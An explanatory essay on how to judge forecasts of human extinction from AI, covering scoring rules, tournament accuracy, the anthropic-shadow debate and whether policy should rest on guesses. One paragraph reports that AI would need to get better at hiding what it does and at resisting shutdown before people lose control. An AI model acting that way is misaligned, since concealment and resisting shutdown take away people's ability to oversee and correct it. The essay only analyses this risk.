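Forecasting sites discourage forecasts of zero. Metaculus scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so someone who gives zero to an event that then occurs gets an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this pushes unsure forecasters towards the top of their range. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the true risk is one in a million and a 40% chance that it is 1%. Her best answer under the scoring rule is the average, about 0.4%, though her median is one in a million. They suggest the median may be closer to what we mean by her belief. For most purposes the average is closer, because it is the chance she gives to extinction actually happening, and anyone deciding what to do about the risk needs that number.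 In any case, the infinite penalty gives forecasters no reason to avoid zero when the event is extinction, because nobody would be left to receive it.

### Fifty per cent by 2030

An AI must exist before it can cause human extinction, so someone who gives a 50% chance to extinction from AI by the end of 2030 must give at least a 50% chance that an AI able to cause it will exist by then. The second chance must be higher than 50% unless such an AI would be certain to kill everyone before the deadline.

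For AI to cause human extinction within four years, the AI has to arrive, somebody or something has to direct it towards killing people, the attempt has to succeed completely, and all of this has to happen before the four years are up. For the probability of extinction to reach 50%, these four conditions need an average probability of 84% each, given the ones before. At 70% each, the combined probability is 24%.

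Few forecasters expect advanced AI early enough to easily support a 50% chance of extinction by the end of 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose timelines are among the earliest of any prominent forecaster, had a median of around mid-2029 in April 2026 for AI that matches the best human experts. Someone with that timeline might give such AI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. To believe in a 50% chance of extinction by then, they would have to think either that this AI had an 83% chance of killing everyone almost immediately after it arrived, or that weaker AI could cause extinction.

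The tournament's participants were much further from such a view. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave a 1% probability, and domain experts 9%, that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Those numbers set an approximate ceiling on the probability that AGI causes extinction by 2030. The ceiling is only approximate because AGI could cause extinction before Bostrom had affirmed that it exists.

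Extinction within a few years would also require rapid advances in AI. Axios reported that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what it does and resisting shutdown, among other things. Given how fast AI has improved, that could happen in four years, but someone who puts the chance of extinction by then at 50% has to think it probably will.

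The probability of extinction by a fixed date should also fall as that date approaches. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 at 50%, spread evenly over the four years from 2027 to 2030 at 12.5 percentage points each. If humanity has survived to the end of 2029 and she has learned nothing else, her probability should be 20%. If she still says 50%, she must have learned something in those three years that made her more worried.

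### Forecasts whose deadlines have passed

There has not yet been much chance to test forecasts of extinction from AI. One of the first prominent deadlines is the end of 2027, when Greg Colbourn's bet on the end of the world falls due. In 2024 he thought there was about a 50% chance that he would never have to pay. The tournament's first extinction forecasts are for 2030.

A larger number of forecasts about what AI would be able to do have reached their target dates. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to predict how far AI would progress by the end of the year. The research group Epoch AI compared their median answers with what happened.

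| Forecast for the end of 2025 | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
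| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Half of these forecasters expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Their 2025 forecasts were good on most tests of ability, and when they were badly wrong about AI itself, they had usually expected too little. For example, OpenAI raised from "medium" to "high" its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological or similar weapons, which the forecasters had given only a 30% chance.

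That record is weak evidence about whether their dates for human-level AI are right, and even weaker evidence about extinction. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. Someone can expect test scores to climb quickly and still have a late timeline because they think the tests are a poor measure of the work people do. They can also be right about both test scores and timelines but wrong about whether AI will cause human extinction.

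### What survival teaches

Suppose a deadline for extinction passes and people are still here. How much should that count against the person who set it?

The answer depends on the probability each forecaster gave to survival. A worried forecaster who gave extinction a 50% chance gave survival 50%, while a sceptic who gave extinction 1% gave survival 99%. Survival therefore favours the sceptic's forecast by 99 to 50, or about 2 to 1. If the worried forecaster had given extinction 10%, the ratio would be 99 to 90, or 1.1 to 1. The last column shows how confident an onlooker should be that the sceptic's forecast was right, if she initially thought both forecasts equally likely to be right.

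| Worried forecaster's credence | Ratio in favour of a sceptic at 1% | Onlooker's credence in the sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| 50% | 2 to 1 | 66% |
| 90% | 9.9 to 1 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 9,900 to 1 | 99.99% |

Survival past the deadline would therefore be decisive evidence against a near-certain forecast of extinction, but only weak evidence against a forecast of 10%. If one person forecasts a 10% chance of extinction in every coming decade and another forecasts 1%, humanity would have to survive for more than three centuries before the evidence favoured the lower forecast by 20 to 1. If humanity survives to the start of 2028, the evidence will favour a sceptic's 1% over Colbourn's 50% by about 2 to 1. One toss landing heads is equally strong evidence that a coin has two heads rather than being fair.

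Survival is even weaker evidence if nobody expected much danger in the period survived. Someone who gives a 10% chance to extinction by 2036 may give only 0.1% to the years before 2030, because she thinks AI won't be capable of it until later. She and the sceptic both expect to be alive at the end of 2029, so being alive then is almost no evidence for either view. Similarly, the years people have lived safely with chatbots are evidence about the risk from chatbots, but much weaker evidence about the risk from more capable AI.

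The same reasoning applies to a person's overall credence. Suppose Nora thinks there is a 24% chance that AGI will ever cause extinction, and half of that probability falls before 2037. If she survives until then and learns nothing else, her estimate should drop to about 14%. If just one of the 24 percentage points fell before 2037, it should drop only to about 23%.

### The anthropic shadow

These calculations treat survival as evidence like any other, which some people think is a mistake. The political scientist Ryan Briggs had pointed out that people have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the blog Cold Button Issues, replied that this record should not comfort anyone, because nobody would be here to count a prediction of doom that had come true.

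The idea comes from *Anthropic Shadow*, in which Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have prevented observers from existing. In one of their examples, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and life has only a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Imagine 100 such planets at the start of a period. Fifty have no eruption, and five have one and survive it. The 55 surviving planets have had five eruptions between them, or one in 11, although the true rate is one in two. A survivor who trusts the record seems to underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. For events that would certainly kill everyone, they wrote that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

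Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this overlooks half of the evidence. Life rarely lasts long on a planet with frequent deadly eruptions, so its survival is evidence that they are rare. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out. Suppose life has survived for 11 periods, and geologists find exactly one eruption in that time. That history is about 72 times as likely if eruptions occur in one period in 11 as if they occur in one in two. The 10% chance of surviving the eruption is the same at both rates, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and survivors can estimate the rate directly from the record.

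Defenders of the anthropic shadow sometimes compare survivors to someone who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only fish longer than six inches, so her catch is no evidence about whether the pond contains smaller ones. Thomas answers that the comparison fails because the size of the holes doesn't depend on what is in the pond, whereas the existence of people depends a lot on how often volcanoes erupt. He also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth in safety and could have seen life there end. She would certainly count its survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. The human survivor knows everything the Martian knows about the Earth, so he should draw the same conclusion.

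Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* uses Russian roulette to argue that survival is evidence about risk. One gun fires 999 times out of 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, and after the first round can keep it or switch for the second. Players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both about one time in 1,000. A player who survives the first round should therefore treat that as evidence of having picked the safer gun, and keep it.

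Philosophers disagree about how people should reason from their own existence, but the two main approaches give the same answer in an example from a comment on Rose (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post about Thomas's paper. In the example, a world faces either a 50% or a 10% risk of destruction after its first year, and the two are equally likely at the start. After one year of survival, both approaches lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to about 36%, as ordinary probability theory does.

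Crisford could make the shadow reappear only by assuming that there are many inhabited planets and that you should think of yourself as a random choice from the observers whose planets are exactly as old as yours. With a broader group, the effect disappears or becomes a different argument. The commenter doubted that anyone had ever defended the narrower choice. The question isn't fully settled, because Scott Alexander, who joined the discussion, thought the assumption might be no stranger than others in this field.

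But the objection is weak for forecasts about AI, because the people who will judge Colbourn's forecast already exist and can work out today what they should think if they are alive in 2028. They are in the same position as someone about to pull a trigger without knowing which gun it is. The better reply to Briggs is that past prophets mostly had different reasons for their predictions, so their failures provide little evidence about AI.

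### The tournament's record on AI progress

When extinction forecasts can't be checked for years, the next best test is whether the forecasters were right about other questions. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published its follow-up study, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. Both groups had expected much less AI progress than occurred. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual outcomes.

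| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups forecast badly, but the experts were more accurate than the superforecasters. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each outcome and multiplying the results gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. That ratio is too high because the four outcomes aren't independent. Language models improved faster than people had expected, which probably explains most of all four results. If so, the ratio should be closer to 2 to 1 or 4 to 1.

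It does fit an earlier pattern. Sarma and colleagues describe contests that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which forecasters predicted AI test scores. The superforecasters' predictions fell furthest below the real scores. They were still too low in the second year, although machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by then.

The test scores give only limited reason to dismiss the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100. The probability of extinction depends on when dangerous AI arrives and how dangerous it is, and the scores are relevant mostly to the timing. When the organisers told them to assume AGI by 2070, superforecasters still gave a median of only 1% for extinction by 2100, compared with the experts' 6%. Correcting their timelines alone would therefore raise their median to about 1% at most and leave most of the disagreement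 in place.

Superforecasters may have underestimated AI progress because they assume that things will mostly go on as before, which would also lead them to underestimate the risk of a disaster caused by AI. The tournament's results on green technology are a reason for caution about that explanation. Forecasters expected the technology to advance faster than it did, and experts on the subject made larger errors than superforecasters. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. AI experts also expected more change than superforecasters did, but in their field that forecast was more accurate.

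Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute also found practically no correlation between a participant's accuracy and the probability they gave to extinction. The record so far therefore gives no basis for trusting one group's extinction forecasts over the other's. The lack of correlation doesn't rule out a link between extinction forecasts and accuracy about AI specifically, because the accuracy scores combined questions about AI with questions about hydrogen, nuclear weapons and other topics. Someone who had foreseen the progress in AI but misjudged the price of hydrogen would have ended up with an average score.

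### Whether policy should rest on guesses

Narayanan and Kapoor think no record of this kind could ever be enough. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction from AI. No one has a theory for calculating the risk either, as physicists do for asteroids. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgement, and in the tournament a high estimate among AI experts (12%) was at least 100 times a low one among superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't use such numbers to justify restricting AI, since a state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine.

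They add that a good record on ordinary questions can't show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. Two forecasters might both give the true probability of every event, except that one never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, telling the two apart with 95% confidence would take about 100 million questions with a logarithmic score and about a trillion with a Brier score.

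This point matters for ordinary tournaments, where few of the questions are about very rare events, but a test made up entirely of rare events would need far fewer questions. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and her numbers are right, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them happens. Ezra Karger's proposal to use events such as deaths from lightning would make such a test possible. Researchers would still have to assume that a person who judges lightning well also judges AI well, and Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case against that assumption.

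Some people who give numbers acknowledge that their numbers are guesses. Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the risk at 10 to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios. He was describing the quality of his evidence without withdrawing his estimate, and a guess of 10 to 20% is still very different from a guess of one in a million.

Grace accepts that the forecasts in her survey of AI researchers are probably unreliable, but argues that governments cannot do without guesses, because deciding whether to hurry a technology or regulate it carefully is already a bet on how much good and harm it will do. Without a trustworthy model, she thinks, the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's own unstated guesses. She adds that even rough answers were enough to disprove the common claim that nobody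 who works in AI worries about extinction. Hickman (2024), a Metaculus employee, likewise argues in a reply, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, that probabilities for rare and unprecedented events are useful for policy.

Suppose a restriction on AI would delay new medicines, causing the equivalent of a million deaths, but would cut the probability of extinction by a tenth. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the expected benefit exceeds this loss if the probability of extinction is above 0.125%. A government that rejects the restriction because of those deaths is acting as if the risk is lower than that, even if no official states a figure. The government also doesn't need a precise estimate. The median superforecaster and the median AI expert in the tournament gave estimates that differed by a factor of eight, but both were above 0.125%.

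Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the assumption that the restriction lowers the risk. They prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they think that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely. A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident about which policies would raise it. The reader added that a policy chosen to work across the whole range of estimates should also work if the risk is high.
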